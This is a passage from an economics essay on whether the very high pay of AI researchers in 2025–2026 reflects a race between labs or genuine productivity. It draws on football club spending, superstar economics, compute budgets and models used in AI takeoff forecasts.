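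Clubs that had already qualified seem to have spent more because their rivals were about to spend more. Green and colleagues call this an arms race, but only in the larger leagues. In the smaller leagues, an extra group-stage place raised squad values only at clubs that had just missed out. A lab with a modest lead might likewise have to raise pay because the lab behind it sees a better chance of winning.

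The study's main weakness is that it doesn't measure pay. Most clubs keep their payrolls private, so Green and colleagues used a website's estimates of players' market value. In France and Italy, where payroll figures were available, the two measures had a correlation of 0.91. But a squad's value can rise without anyone getting a raise, if the club buys better players or its players have a good World Cup. The results show that clubs invest more in talent when the expected prize grows, but not how much more they pay for the same talent.

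The estimates also depend on how the study measures a club's distance from qualifying. When Green and colleagues used points instead of league positions, the effect of a group-stage place fell to 13% for clubs that had qualified and 8% for those that had narrowly missed. The effect of a playoff place mostly disappeared.

A wage bill larger than revenue doesn't prove that a club is paying for the prize, because owners may accept losses for other reasons. Some just want to win. Deloitte reports worsening losses in all three divisions below the Premier League, including two in which promotion brings in relatively little. Owners may also expect somebody to rescue the club if it runs out of money. English clubs went through 59 insolvencies between 1992 and 2019, and almost all of them survived. Still, a prize of £120 million must make overspending much more tempting.

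### What carries over to AI labs

The defence case applies best to the early years of a hiring boom, when money can grow much faster than the number of trained people. Goolsbee estimated that physicists' pay rose by a little more than half as much as spending, in percentage terms. If that held for much larger changes, doubling spending would raise pay by about half. Applying a figure from such a small change to AI, where spending has grown many times over, is risky, but the estimate suggests that a boom could raise pay a great deal without any race.

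Romer could treat scientists as almost the only input to research because equipment made up just 5 to 7% of university research spending. AI labs spend far more on chips than on researchers, so his argument has to be adjusted for them. More money could buy more AI research even with a fixed number of researchers, as long as the labs could get the chips. The extra chips would also raise each researcher's marginal product, so a rise in AI pay is less likely than the rise in physicists' pay to be only a higher price for the same work.

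How long the higher pay lasts depends on what keeps newcomers out. After the defence build-up, American universities took most of a decade to train many more scientists. In finance, high pay lasted 30 years, although that was long enough for banks to train new people many times over. The shortage of people with experience on very large clusters could also keep AI pay high for a long time, even if a takeoff never came. AI has no obvious equivalent of the advantage that having a father at the bank gives people entering finance, but recommendations from former colleagues may limit entry in much the same way.

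Football clubs know much more than AI labs do about the people they bid for. Millions of people can watch a striker play every week, so a rival club knows almost as much about him as his own club does. *To the highest bidder* (Burguet and Sákovics, 2016) models this market as clubs bidding for individual players who might otherwise join a competitor. At an AI lab, much of a researcher's best work is secret, and it is often hard to tell who on the team was responsible for it. A rival that outbids the researcher's employer has to wonder why the employer, which knew more, let the researcher go. This should make labs more cautious about bidding for people without a public reputation, and might concentrate any race premium on the few who have one.

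The largest difference is that Championship clubs compete for a largely fixed prize. However much they spend, only three win promotion, and the Premier League has already agreed most of the television money with broadcasters. If AI labs all pay more for research, they may still get better models and more customers between them, so they could all earn the money back. This makes overspending by labs harder to interpret. A Championship club whose wage bill exceeds its revenue is almost certainly betting on promotion or relying on a generous owner. OpenAI's stock compensation also exceeded its revenue, but a company in a fast-growing market could reasonably spend that much on research even if it had no rivals.

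## Can AI researchers' pay in 2025 and 2026 be explained without a race?

Most of what ordinary AI researchers earned in 2025 and 2026 can be explained without a race. Labs had enormous compute budgets and few people who knew how to use them well, so even a small improvement in how compute was used could pay for a large salary. Stars would probably still earn far more than their colleagues even if nobody cared about being first. The sudden jump in offers in the summer of 2025 and attempts to weaken a rival by luring away its staff are harder to explain without a race.

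"Without a race" means that being ahead earns a lab nothing beyond what the progress itself earns, so *r* in the first section's formula is zero. Labs may still compete for staff.

### What labs offered the stars

The best-known figure, $100 million, has been used for both total pay packages and signing bonuses. In 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, claimed that Meta had offered some of his employees packages of that size and that nobody of significance had accepted, as Kopytoff reports. Other accounts described signing bonuses of up to $100 million. Meta's spokesman Andy Stone denied that anyone had received such a bonus and said the figure combined various kinds of pay, according to 宁. A signing bonus is paid at the start, while a $100 million package spread evenly over four years comes to $25 million a year, some of which may depend on the share price or on the employee staying.

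Andrew Tulloch's case has caused more confusion. Tulloch worked at Meta for 11 years, then joined OpenAI and later co-founded the startup Thinking Machines Lab. Meta tried to rehire him with a package worth up to $1.5 billion, according to 凤凰网's *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026), which relays reporting by the Wall Street Journal. That total depended on the largest possible bonuses and exceptional growth in Meta's share price. Tulloch refused the offer but joined Meta a few months later for undisclosed pay.

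Andrew Tulloch announced in September 2026 that he was leaving Meta, after waiting for it to launch its new models and its Muse assistant, according to Albergotti (2026), in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*. Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, refers to a researcher who left Meta a year after being recruited with a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion. This researcher seems to be Tulloch, but the reported package was the one he turned down.

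Epoch AI bases its figure of more than $30 million a year for stars on news reports, so the figure isn't independent confirmation of those reports. Its lower figures have better support. The million-dollar figure for most frontier-lab researchers comes from Levels.fyi, where employees report their own pay, and the $50,000 figure for postdocs comes from National Science Foundation data.

Some of the money that companies spend on stars never appears as pay. Google paid $2.7 billion to license the technology of Character.AI, a chatbot startup, and rehired its two founders in the same deal. When the rest of Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, Disney opened the bidding for some of its remaining technology licences at $20 million. AI technology ages quickly, but the difference suggests that Google mostly wanted the people. By one count, there have been at least six deals of this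 kind, worth more than $40 billion in total. This total doesn't measure pay, because much of the money goes to the startups' investors, and about half of the total is Nvidia's deal for a startup's chip technology.

### What everyone else earned

Anthropic's prospectus gives the most reliable figures for a whole company. Kabir reports that Anthropic spent $1.7 billion on its employees in the third quarter of 2026, or $106,920 per person per month. That is about $1.28 million a year, averaged over all employees, including sales staff and lawyers. Fortune (2026) reports that in August Anthropic was advertising base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000 for staff software engineers, a senior grade. Shares therefore probably account for much of the average.

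The staff bill was only a tenth of Anthropic's revenue for the quarter, which was $17.0 billion according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Championship football clubs, by comparison, spend nearly all their revenue on wages. Anthropic still made an operating loss, but it could cover its pay from ordinary sales without first winning a prize.

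At the $83 share price of Anthropic's November listing, the employee options and stock units in its prospectus covered shares worth $232.5 billion, or about $43.9 million per employee, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026). The prospectus gives only totals, so it doesn't show how much any one employee holds. Staff also hadn't yet worked long enough to earn the stock units.

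Most of this wealth comes from investors later deciding that Anthropic was worth far more, not from pay it offered to attract people. An option lets an employee buy a share at a fixed price, which companies normally set at the share's value on the day they grant the option. That price averages $2.91 for Anthropic's options. If Anthropic followed the usual practice, the shares under option were worth about $1 million per employee when it granted the options and about $28 million at the listing.

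In October 2025, more than 600 OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of stock, and 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million each, according to 宁. The others sold about $8 million each on average. These sales could include stock awarded over several years, so they are a poor guide to anyone's annual pay.

In China, 华尔街见闻 describes a pay scale with roughly the same proportions as Epoch AI's. A yuan is worth about 14 US cents.

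| Group | Number of people | Yearly package |
|---|---|---|
| Top stars | A few on each company's model team | Can exceed 100 million yuan |
| Well-known researchers | 10 to 20 at each large company | More than 10 million yuan |
| Top new graduates | Dozens at each company | 5 million yuan or more |
| Frontline researchers | The largest group | 2 to 3 million yuan |

Star researchers earn perhaps 30 to 50 times as much as frontline researchers, compared with about 30 times on Epoch AI's scale. These figures are for whole packages, not just salaries. A doctoral candidate who joined ByteDance for 6 million yuan a year said the sum included bonuses, options and special shares tied to the company's AI business. Headhunters and unnamed employees supplied most of the figures, including the claim that an ordinary researcher's baseline pay doubled in a year.

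Ordinary pay in Israel is broadly similar. Companies there offer sought-after researchers 50,000 to 90,000 shekels a month plus stock options, according to Globes' *AI researchers command lavish salaries* (2026). The top of that range is very roughly $300,000 to $400,000 a year. Developers of generative AI in Israel earned about 46,800 shekels a month on average in early 2025, but their jobs are different, so comparing the two figures doesn't show how much researchers' pay has risen.

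### Small differences in ability

The superstar effect could explain most of the pay gap between star researchers and everyone else. Sherwin Rosen described it in *The Economics of Superstars* (1981), and Anson Ho applies it to AI in the Epoch AI essay.

In a large market, a tiny advantage can be worth a lot of money. Suppose a star researcher's judgement makes a chatbot worth 10 cents a year more to each user than the next-best researcher's would. The star is then worth $100 million a year more than the next-best researcher if the chatbot has a billion users, but only $1,000 more if it has 10,000. Ho finds the same pattern across occupations. Actors at the 90th percentile earn 4.2 times as much as the median actor, while the ratio is 1.4 for truck drivers, who can serve only one client at a time.

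The superstar effect also requires that a lab can't make up for less able researchers by hiring more of them. In Ho's example of ten experiments, a star gets three insights and every very good researcher gets the same two. If each insight is worth $20 million, a lab that already employs one very good researcher gains nothing from hiring a second but gains $20 million from hiring a star, who is only one and a half times as good.

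This result depends heavily on the very good researchers all having the same two insights. If each instead learned something from two experiments at random, two of them would together get 3.6 insights on average, more than the star's three, and the lab would do better to hire two very good people. Real researchers presumably fall between these cases, and Ho knows of no good way to measure their quality. Existing tests use small, isolated tasks, whereas work at a lab can involve millions of lines of code and a lot of coordination.

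Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad*, reject the idea of a "10x engineer" who achieves ten times as much as their peers. They cite a study of scientific papers from 1900 to 2011 in which larger collaborations consistently had more impact, which is a good reason to doubt that one researcher can do the work of ten. But the superstar effect can explain very high pay even if nobody is that much better, and a large team still needs somebody to choose its experiments. Ho acknowledges that labs may misjudge how much quality matters, in which case some of the pay is a mistake.

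Ho treats the race as something that amplifies the superstar effect, not as a competing explanation. As an illustration, suppose that a star adds 30 times as much progress at the margin as an ordinary researcher, and that a race makes progress 2.5 times as valuable:

| | Ordinary researcher | Star | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worth without a race | $400,000 | $12 million | 30 |
| Worth with a race | $1 million | $30 million | 30 |

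The race adds $18 million to the star's value and $600,000 to the ordinary researcher's, but the ratio between them doesn't change. Stars' pay can therefore be 30 times ordinary pay with or without a race.

The superstar effect explains timing much less well. ChatGPT already had a huge audience before June 2025, and labs were already short of compute, so neither condition can have changed enough in a few weeks to explain Meta's offers. The superstar effect also doesn't explain why ordinary researchers' pay would double in a year. If anything, a growing audience should widen the gap between their pay and that of the stars.

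### Bigger compute budgets

For a lab that spends $10 billion a year on compute, a 1% saving is worth $100 million a year, even if the lab has no competitors. Matt Deitke's package from Meta averages $62.5 million a year, so he would cover it by making a $10 billion compute budget about 0.6% more effective. A researcher who earns $2 million a year would have to make that budget only 0.02% more effective.

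Real budgets are at least this large. Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term compute alone in the third quarter of 2026, according to Rijo. Saving 1% of that would have paid for about 155 average employees for the quarter. The company has also committed to spend a total of $895.4 billion on compute, and Mowshowitz thinks it will need more. One per cent of those commitments is about $9 billion, more than Anthropic would spend on its staff in a year at the third quarter's rate.

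These sums overstate what any one person is worth if someone else would soon have had the same idea. If a colleague would have found the 1% improvement a month later, finding it first saves about $8 million in total, rather than $100 million a year. The lab also has little reason to pay even that much unless another employer wants the researcher. That employer doesn't have to be in a race, because any company with a large compute budget would like to get more out of it.

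Economists have used similar reasoning to explain executives' pay. Xavier Gabaix and Augustin Landier (2008), in *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?*, model firms of different sizes that compete for chief executives of slightly different ability. They estimate that replacing the 250th-best chief executive with the very best would raise a firm's value by only 0.016%. At a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, even that is a lot of money. With their main assumptions, pay follows the rule

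*pay ∝ (size of a typical large firm)^(2/3) × (size of the executive's own firm)^(1/3)*

If every large firm doubles in size, chief executives' pay doubles too, even though none of them has become a better manager. If only one firm doubles, it pays about 26% more. Gabaix and Landier attribute the whole sixfold rise in American chief executives' pay between 1980 and 2003 to a sixfold rise in the market value of large companies.

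If AI researchers' pay followed the same rule, with compute spending in place of market value, it should have risen by about 70% in 2026. The four largest cloud companies planned to increase their capital spending by more than 70% that year, from about $410 billion to over $700 billion, according to 宁. In China, Tencent's capital spending in the second quarter was 176% higher than a year earlier, and Alibaba's was 75% higher. Their combined spending slightly more than doubled, and the pay that an ordinary Chinese researcher would accept also roughly doubled.

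This match may be partly luck. The Chinese figures leave out ByteDance, one of the biggest buyers of AI talent, and include data centres that mainly serve cloud customers. The race may also be why companies are building so many data centres. The race would then raise pay, but only because researchers with more compute add more progress, so that part of their pay isn't a race premium.

The rule doesn't explain Meta's offers as well. Under it, a company with eight times the compute of a typical rival would pay only twice as much, so size alone wouldn't lead it to pay ten times the going rate. Meta may instead have had too few people for its compute. A headhunter quoted in 华尔街见闻 said that compute and data go to waste without the right people. Even without a rival, a company with plenty of chips and a weak research team should pay a great deal for its first few good hires and less for later ones.

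### Results that someone already knows

A lab that hires a researcher from a competitor also gets what that person has already learned. One complete experiment on a large model can use tens of millions of yuan of compute, or even more than 100 million, according to 华尔街见闻. For example, if a researcher knows the results of five experiments that cost 50 million yuan each, a lab that would otherwise have run all five saves 250 million yuan by hiring that person, which is 25 times a pay package of 10 million yuan a year.

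Payment for such trade secrets depends on where a researcher has worked as well as how good they are. A lab needs to learn each result only once, and the knowledge loses value as methods change. Trade secrets could therefore explain large payments at the start of a contract better than high pay in its fourth year.

They also fit the raises people get for changing employers. An employee of one Chinese company said the company was modelling its data operation on ByteDance's and hiring ByteDance staff job by job, at double their pay. Another researcher's pay rose from 1 million to 3 million yuan with a move to a leading company. Colleagues had boldly guessed a 50% raise. But the new employers may also have been paying for future work that the old ones had undervalued.

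Secrecy can raise pay in a more ordinary way, because many researchers like to publish. Sanders and Schneier cite evidence that industry research jobs that allow publication attract people at salaries about 20% lower than comparable jobs that don't. By that estimate, a lab that stopped its researchers from publishing would have to pay them about 25% more. That increase can't explain a doubling of pay, and competition is one of the main reasons labs keep results secret.

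### Sudden jumps and matching offers

One new bidder with a lot of money can quickly raise researchers' pay, even if their work hasn't become more valuable. Meta was such a bidder in the summer of 2025. Its bidding explains why other labs had to pay more, but not why Meta was in such a hurry. Mark Zuckerberg told staff that he would do "what it takes for Meta to lead the way", according to Kopytoff. That sounds like a race, although chief executives say similar things in markets where nobody expects a decisive winner.

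Some Chinese recruiters explicitly pay people to start quickly. One AI company offers new recruits a signing bonus of three months' pay if they start within a week, two months' pay if they start within two weeks, and nothing if they take more than three. Someone on 3 million yuan a year would lose 750,000 yuan by taking more than three weeks. The purpose is to give recruits less time to hesitate, which many of them would use to negotiate with other companies, so the bonus shouldn't be read as the value of a few weeks of research.

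Companies also raise pay to keep the staff they have. At the end of 2025 ByteDance increased its spending on bonuses by 35% and on raises by even more. It also introduced new grades with higher pay limits, partly because its best-paid researchers no longer fitted the old ones. In 2026 it set a price for the shares that only its AI staff receive and began offering to buy them back.

The cost of repeating experiments can't explain these measures, since ByteDance already knows its own results, but the value of the researchers' future work might. If a researcher's work is worth 5 million yuan a year to ByteDance and the researcher earns 2 million, it makes sense for ByteDance to match a rival's offer of 4 million whether or not there is a race. A race premium would show up only if ByteDance paid more than the work is worth, for example to keep a researcher away from Tencent.

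ByteDance also protects itself against losing staff by hiring more people than it needs. An employee said that in some core research areas it keeps two teams of similar ability, so that if a competitor hires the whole of one team, the other can take over. If the two teams would mostly find the same things, the second adds little research and makes more sense as a backup. But a company with no interest in being first might still keep a backup team if competitors were trying to hire its researchers.

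Another practice that 华尔街见闻 describes is much harder to explain without rivalry. An employee of a large company said the company had identified the ten people who mattered most to a competitor and was trying to lure all of them away. If they wouldn't join, it would encourage them to found startups and help them find investors. The competitor would then lose them even though the company gained neither their work nor their secrets.

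This comes from one anonymous employee, and helping someone find investors costs far less than hiring them. It still suggests that at least one company values a rival's losses, but a company could want a weaker competitor without expecting a takeoff.

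## How could a race premium be mistaken for higher research productivity?

In a race, a lab may pay as much for a researcher who adds very little progress as it otherwise would for one who adds a great deal. High pay can therefore be mistaken for evidence that researchers add a great deal of progress, and that AI able to do their work could speed up AI research enormously. Comparing pay with the price of compute helps, because a race makes both worth more to a lab, but the comparison still can't show whether researchers have become more productive.

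### From high pay to faster progress

Labs choose to pay researchers millions of dollars when they could spend the same money on chips. If compute were all that limited research, an additional researcher would have no experiments to run, and no lab would pay much for one. So a shortage of researchers must be slowing progress. AI systems that could do the same work would end the shortage, and research would speed up greatly because a lab could run thousands of copies.

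Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that labs are short of compute for experiments, not researchers. A reader replied that OpenAI seemed to spend about as much on salaries as on compute for experiments, and that it was ahead of Google despite having less compute. "So not clear to me that researchers aren't the bottleneck," the reader wrote, especially if a few people are far more skilled than the rest. Others have gone further and treated top researchers' salaries as a sign of how much progress one more such researcher would add.

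Even in a race, high pay is good evidence that labs think another researcher adds something, because a race multiplies the value of the progress a researcher adds, and any multiple of zero is zero. But high pay is poor evidence of how much the researcher adds. In the earlier level two-lab race, with a $1 trillion prize and κ at 0.075, a researcher on $2 million a year pays for themselves by saving the lab less than five minutes. In the first section's example without a race, the same $2 million bought a whole day of progress.

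The last step is weak even without a race. Pay reflects what one more researcher would add, but thousands of AI researchers would have to share the same chips. As Inference Magazine told another reader, ten times as many researchers would each get a tenth of the compute for experiments. The lab would have more ideas to choose from, which should help somewhat.

### A slightly better model and a much larger profit

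Oliver Sourbut, who thinks compute is the main limit on AI development, proposed another explanation for high pay in 2025. Researchers' judgement about what to try may vary quite smoothly from person to person, and extra researchers working in parallel may add very little, or even get in the way. But being slightly ahead raises a lab's profit steeply, because the lab can charge a large margin only until rivals offer something as good. Customers who arrive in the meantime may also stay. So small differences between researchers make a big difference to profit, and labs bid hard for the few people whose good judgement is already obvious.

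Suppose a lab earns $500 million a month while its model is the best available and almost nothing once a rival matches it. A researcher who brings the release forward by three days is worth about $50 million to the lab, although three days is less than 1% of a year's progress. An AI system that did the same work would be worth the same amount, and it too would speed up the year's research by less than 1%.

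This requires only that customers strongly prefer the best model, not that there be a takeoff. Sourbut's explanation also suggests that automated researchers could be enormously profitable without speeding up progress much, if they kept a lab's best model slightly ahead of its rivals' models.

As in the first section's example, a fourfold rise in pay could mean that a day of progress is now worth four times as much, or that the researcher now adds four days of progress a year instead of one. An AI system that took over the work would add one day a year in the first case and four in the second.

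Sourbut gives reasons to think that skill varies smoothly, but no measurements. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) mentions a survey that suggests otherwise. Eight AI researchers estimated how much faster progress would be if everyone at a lab were as good as its best employee instead of its median one, and their median answer was six times. That effect is large, but it comes from replacing the whole staff, and it is much smaller than the thirtyfold pay gap between stars and ordinary frontier researchers. The survey may therefore conflict with Sourbut's view less than it seems to.

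### Comparing pay with the price of compute

If a lab buys researchers and compute for the same purpose, the value of that purpose affects both. Dividing the first section's cost-minimising rule for researchers by the same rule for compute gives

*pay / price of compute = researcher's marginal product / compute's marginal product*

The value of research cancels out when a lab chooses its mix of researchers and chips. A lab that expects to win trillions of dollars should choose the same mix as a lab that expects ordinary sales, if both want the same amount of research and face the same prices. Relative pay therefore seems to be a way to learn about research without knowing anything about the race.

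Whitfill and Wu build their estimate on this idea. They split a lab's decision in two. The lab first decides how much research it wants, which depends on how much it values progress, and then finds the cheapest mix of people and compute to do it. They study only the second decision, using the equation

*ln(C / N) = σ × ln(w / q) + constant*

Here *C* is research compute, *N* is the number of staff, *w* is pay and *q* is the price of compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how strongly labs shift towards compute when staff become more expensive relative to it. If pay doubles relative to the price of compute, a lab with a σ of 1 doubles its compute per employee. With a σ of 2.58, their first estimate, compute per employee rises about sixfold, and with a σ of zero it stays the same.

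The two estimates differ because they define what a lab buys, and therefore its price, differently. Raw compute became much cheaper relative to wages between 2014 and 2024, and labs bought far more of it per employee, which suggests that they could easily substitute it for people. But their largest models also grew, so an experiment near that scale became more expensive relative to wages. Labs still spent a growing share on compute, as they would if people were of little use without such experiments. The second version of the equation accounts for this by including the compute used to train each lab's models, and σ falls to about zero.

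Neither version is clearly right. Whitfill and Wu have better data for the first, but if it were correct, adding training compute shouldn't have changed the answer. Forethought objects to the second because training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world can run fewer experiments near the largest scale than it could ten years ago. Progress hasn't slowed as it should have if those experiments were the limit.

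Whitfill and Wu calculated average pay from DeepMind's financial statements for 2014 to 2023 and OpenAI's for 2016 to 2018, and filled in the rest from job advertisements, news reports and sites where employees report their pay. The results for DeepMind alone, which has the best wage data, are similar to the main ones. But using only data from 2020 onwards lowers the first estimate to about 1.5, and a different way of calculating the price of compute lowers it to 0.89. An estimate below 1 no longer implies ready substitution, although Whitfill and Wu call that result qualitatively similar.

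The compute data are weaker still. Whitfill and Wu assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year and final training runs used 10%. Assuming the wrong ratio doesn't matter if the true ratio stayed constant, but if it changed, both estimates could be wrong.

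Whitfill and Wu are among Cunningham's co-authors on a paper that calls the earlier findings inconclusive. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) still cites those findings when it raises the possibility that a shortage of experiments could hold back progress. The estimates don't support a much stronger claim.

### How a race can change the ratio anyway

The value of progress cancels out of the equation, but it still affects how much compute a lab buys, and that changes what a researcher can add. Suppose, for illustration, that progress is the square root of the number of researchers multiplied by the amount of compute. The number of researchers can't grow, and labs can buy as much compute as they like at $1 million a unit. A race then makes each unit of progress worth four times as much:

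| | Before the race | During the race | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a unit of progress | $2 million | $8 million | 4 times |
| Researchers | 100 | 100 | none |
| Units of compute | 100 | 1,600 | 16 times |
| Units of progress | 100 | 400 | 4 times |
| Progress from one more researcher | 0.5 units | 2 units | 4 times |
| Pay per researcher | $1 million | $16 million | 16 times |
| Pay as a share of spending | half | half | none |

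The lab buys compute until the progress from another unit is worth just what the unit costs. When progress is worth four times as much, the lab keeps buying until another unit adds only a quarter as much progress as before, which happens at 16 times the original amount of compute. Each researcher then has more compute to work with and adds four times as much progress at the margin. Since that progress is also worth four times as much, pay rises sixteenfold.

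The price of compute hasn't changed, so pay has also risen sixteenfold relative to compute. An economist could correctly infer that an extra researcher now adds far more progress relative to an extra unit of compute, but would be wrong to infer that research productivity has risen, because methods, tools and skills haven't changed. With their original 100 units of compute, the 100 researchers would still make 100 units of progress.

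The race premium is only $12 million of the $16 million by the first section's formula, because rivalry accounts for $6 million of the $8 million that a unit of progress is now worth. The other $4 million is what the researcher would be worth without a race if the lab somehow kept all its compute.

*Why Meta is paying AI engineers 100M* describes something similar at real companies. Salaries are a small part of the cost of training the largest models, so a company that spends tens of billions of dollars on chips can easily afford to pay a few people extremely well to make good use of the chips. The article suggests spending a tenth as much on salaries as on chips.

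The sixteenfold rise depends on the price of compute staying constant. If labs couldn't get any more chips, the race would raise both pay and the price of compute fourfold, and progress wouldn't change. The ratio of pay to the price of compute would stay the same, as the simple version of the argument suggests. Chip prices do rise when every lab buys at once, so real labs are presumably somewhere between these two cases.

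This kind of race makes labs buy more compute, but it wouldn't distort Whitfill and Wu's method, which measures how labs substitute one input for another. In the example, relative pay and compute per researcher both rise sixteenfold, so their equation gives a σ of 1, which is correct for the square-root formula. The mistake comes from treating high relative pay as a sign of better researchers or better tools.

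Denial value would distort the estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute, because part of researchers' pay would not be for their research. Suppose σ is really 2, and pay rises fourfold while the price of compute stays the same. If half of the new pay is to keep researchers away from rivals, the price of their research has only doubled, so the lab increases its compute per researcher fourfold. An economist who sees pay and compute per researcher both rise fourfold will estimate that σ is 1. People and compute will then seem harder to substitute for each other than they are, and a shortage of compute will seem a bigger obstacle to a takeoff.

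Whitfill and Wu's data end in 2024, before Meta's large offers, so a race premium probably wasn't a serious problem for them. It could be for a repeat of the study using pay from 2025 and 2026. The new study would also have to account for AI systems that do some of the research, whereas Whitfill and Wu could assume that people did all of it.

### How pay enters forecasts of a takeoff

Some forecasts estimate how much people contribute to research from their share of research spending. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses labour's 70% share in research generally. For AI labs, Ho and Whitfill (2025) guess in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that about two-thirds of the money goes to compute and the remaining third to people.

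Labour's one-third share of spending matters a great deal to their result. They first estimate the returns to software research, and some of their central estimates exceed 1, the level above which progress speeds itself up. But those estimates apply only if automation increases everything research needs, and a takeoff driven by software alone would add researchers without adding chips. Under a standard formula for combining researchers and chips, they have to multiply the returns by labour's share, which brings all their central estimates below 1.

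A race that raises spending on people and compute equally doesn't change this share, but denial value increases it. The earlier researcher was worth $5 million a year to a lab in a race, but earned $8 million once the lab also paid to keep them from its rival. If the lab spends as much on compute as on pay, people seem to account for half of its research. But only $5 million of every $8 million in pay is for research, so the true share is 5/13, or about 38%. If the returns before this adjustment were 2.3, multiplying them by one half would give 1.15, which implies that progress speeds itself up, while multiplying them by 38% would give 0.88, which implies that it slows down.

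Forecasters who think people and compute are harder to substitute often use another formula:

*speed of progress = [α × C^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)*

*C* is compute and *L* is research labour, whether human or AI, both measured relative to today. At today's amounts, α is compute's share of spending. When ρ is negative, even unlimited labour can't push the speed above a ceiling of *α^(1/ρ)* times today's. Forethought assumes that α is one half, doubts that a ceiling below ten is plausible, and thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. The same correction for denial value changes the ceiling considerably:

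| ρ | Ceiling if people's share is half | Ceiling if people's share is 38% |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 times today's speed | 1.6 times |
| −0.4 | 5.7 times | 3.4 times |
| −0.2 | 32 times | 11 times |

The correction assumes that labs pay no similar premium for chips. But they may pay one when chips are scarce, because buying chips also keeps them from rivals. If the two premiums were equally large, the uncorrected share would be right.

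Higher pay can also make AI systems look more capable. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, proposes comparing people and AI systems by what each can achieve for a given amount of money (METR 2026). Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which people become the better buy. METR tried this on a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. If a race doubled researchers' pay and METR used the new figure, the same improvement would cost about $5,000. The expenditure horizon would then rise, although neither the AI systems nor the researchers had improved.

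A race premium can also make research look less productive than it is. Cunningham and colleagues estimate returns by comparing the growth of progress with the growth of research effort. In their rough calibration, both triple each year, which gives a return of 1. Suppose pay also doubled in a year and made up half of spending. Spending would then grow by a factor of about 4.2, and anyone who used spending to measure research effort would get a return of about 0.76. The paper avoids this mistake by subtracting the growth in the prices of researchers and compute, but there is no ready-made price index for AI research.

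The case for a fast takeoff doesn't have to rely on pay. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland imagine a lab with fewer researchers and less time than today's labs, but the same total compute. If such a lab would make much less progress, a lab with very many fast automated researchers should make much more. This assumes that today's labs aren't already close to the point where extra people stop helping.

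Researchers' guesses provide similar evidence on the other side. A researcher on Google's Gemini models, quoted in Inference Magazine, guessed that the programme would be about five times faster with ten times the compute. If the same relationship held for smaller changes, 1% more compute would mean about 0.7% faster progress, which is close to Ho and Whitfill's two-thirds. The five researchers at leading AI companies interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* also expected a shortage of compute for experiments to hold back automated research. These are only a few people's guesses, but a race premium can't have inflated them.

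### Mistaking higher productivity for a race

Once people know that rivalry can inflate pay, they may blame it for a rise that has another cause. AI tools might really be making researchers more productive. With the square-root formula, a fixed number of researchers and a constant price of compute, two quite different changes have the same effect on a lab's accounts:

| | AI tools let each researcher do the work of four | A race makes progress worth twice as much |
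|---|---|---|
| Pay per researcher | 4 times | 4 times |
| Compute | 4 times | 4 times |
| Pay as a share of spending | half, as before | half, as before |
| Progress | 4 times | 2 times |

Someone who saw only the lab's spending and had read about Meta's offers might easily attribute the whole rise to rivalry. They would miss two-thirds of the increase in progress and fail to see that AI had begun to speed up AI research.

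Researchers do report large gains from AI tools. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey in which technical workers said that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. They also cite a survey of Anthropic staff that found a gain of about four times, a figure they think is very likely too high. Such reports can be badly wrong. A 2025 study by Becker and colleagues found that AI tools had reduced engineers' productivity. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute running AI coding tools had grown a hundredfold in six months, which suggests that the tools have become more useful since that study.

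Epoch AI expects the gains to go especially to people with good research judgement and management experience, who can direct large numbers of AI systems. Their pay would then rise faster than everyone else's for reasons unrelated to a race, although the rise might look exactly like a bidding war over stars.

Better tools can also mislead economists who compare pay with the price of compute. In an appendix, Whitfill and Wu explain that if researchers became more productive and better at using compute, their pay and the compute each one used would both rise, which would look as if labs were replacing expensive people with chips. To guard against this, they repeated the analysis using only the part of labs' pay that local wages for skilled workers could predict. The results barely changed for either version of the model, with a σ of 2.77 for the first and 0.13 for the second. The check works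 only if local wages don't depend on what happens inside the labs. That is harder to believe in 2026, at least in San Francisco, where the labs' hiring may have pushed up the pay of other skilled workers.

If AI tools replace researchers instead of helping them, productivity can rise without raising pay, because labs need fewer people. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes detecting this by tracking compute's share of research spending, which should grow as AI systems take over human work. A race premium could hide that growth. Suppose a lab spends $1 billion each on compute and pay, then automates half of its researchers' jobs and doubles its compute spending. If pay per researcher stayed the same, compute's share would rise from 50% to 80%. But if a race quadruples the pay of the remaining researchers, the lab spends $2 billion on compute and $2 billion on pay, so compute's share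 is still 50%.

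## What evidence would tell a race premium from higher productivity?

The best evidence would be money a lab spends without getting any research in return, or a change in pay when the race changes but research doesn't. By late 2026 there was some evidence of both. It makes higher productivity an unlikely cause of the jump in offers in 2025, but it doesn't separate a race premium from the effect of bigger compute budgets, which would produce many of the same results.

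### People taken from a rival

If there is a race premium, a lab should pay more for a researcher it takes from a direct rival than for an equally good one from elsewhere, because the hire also slows the rival down. With the earlier figures for a race between two evenly matched labs, a lab would pay up to $8 million a year for someone who would otherwise work for its rival, but only up to $5 million for someone who would otherwise stay at a university. If better tools, rather than the race, had raised the researcher's value to $5 million, the lab would pay up to $5 million for either.

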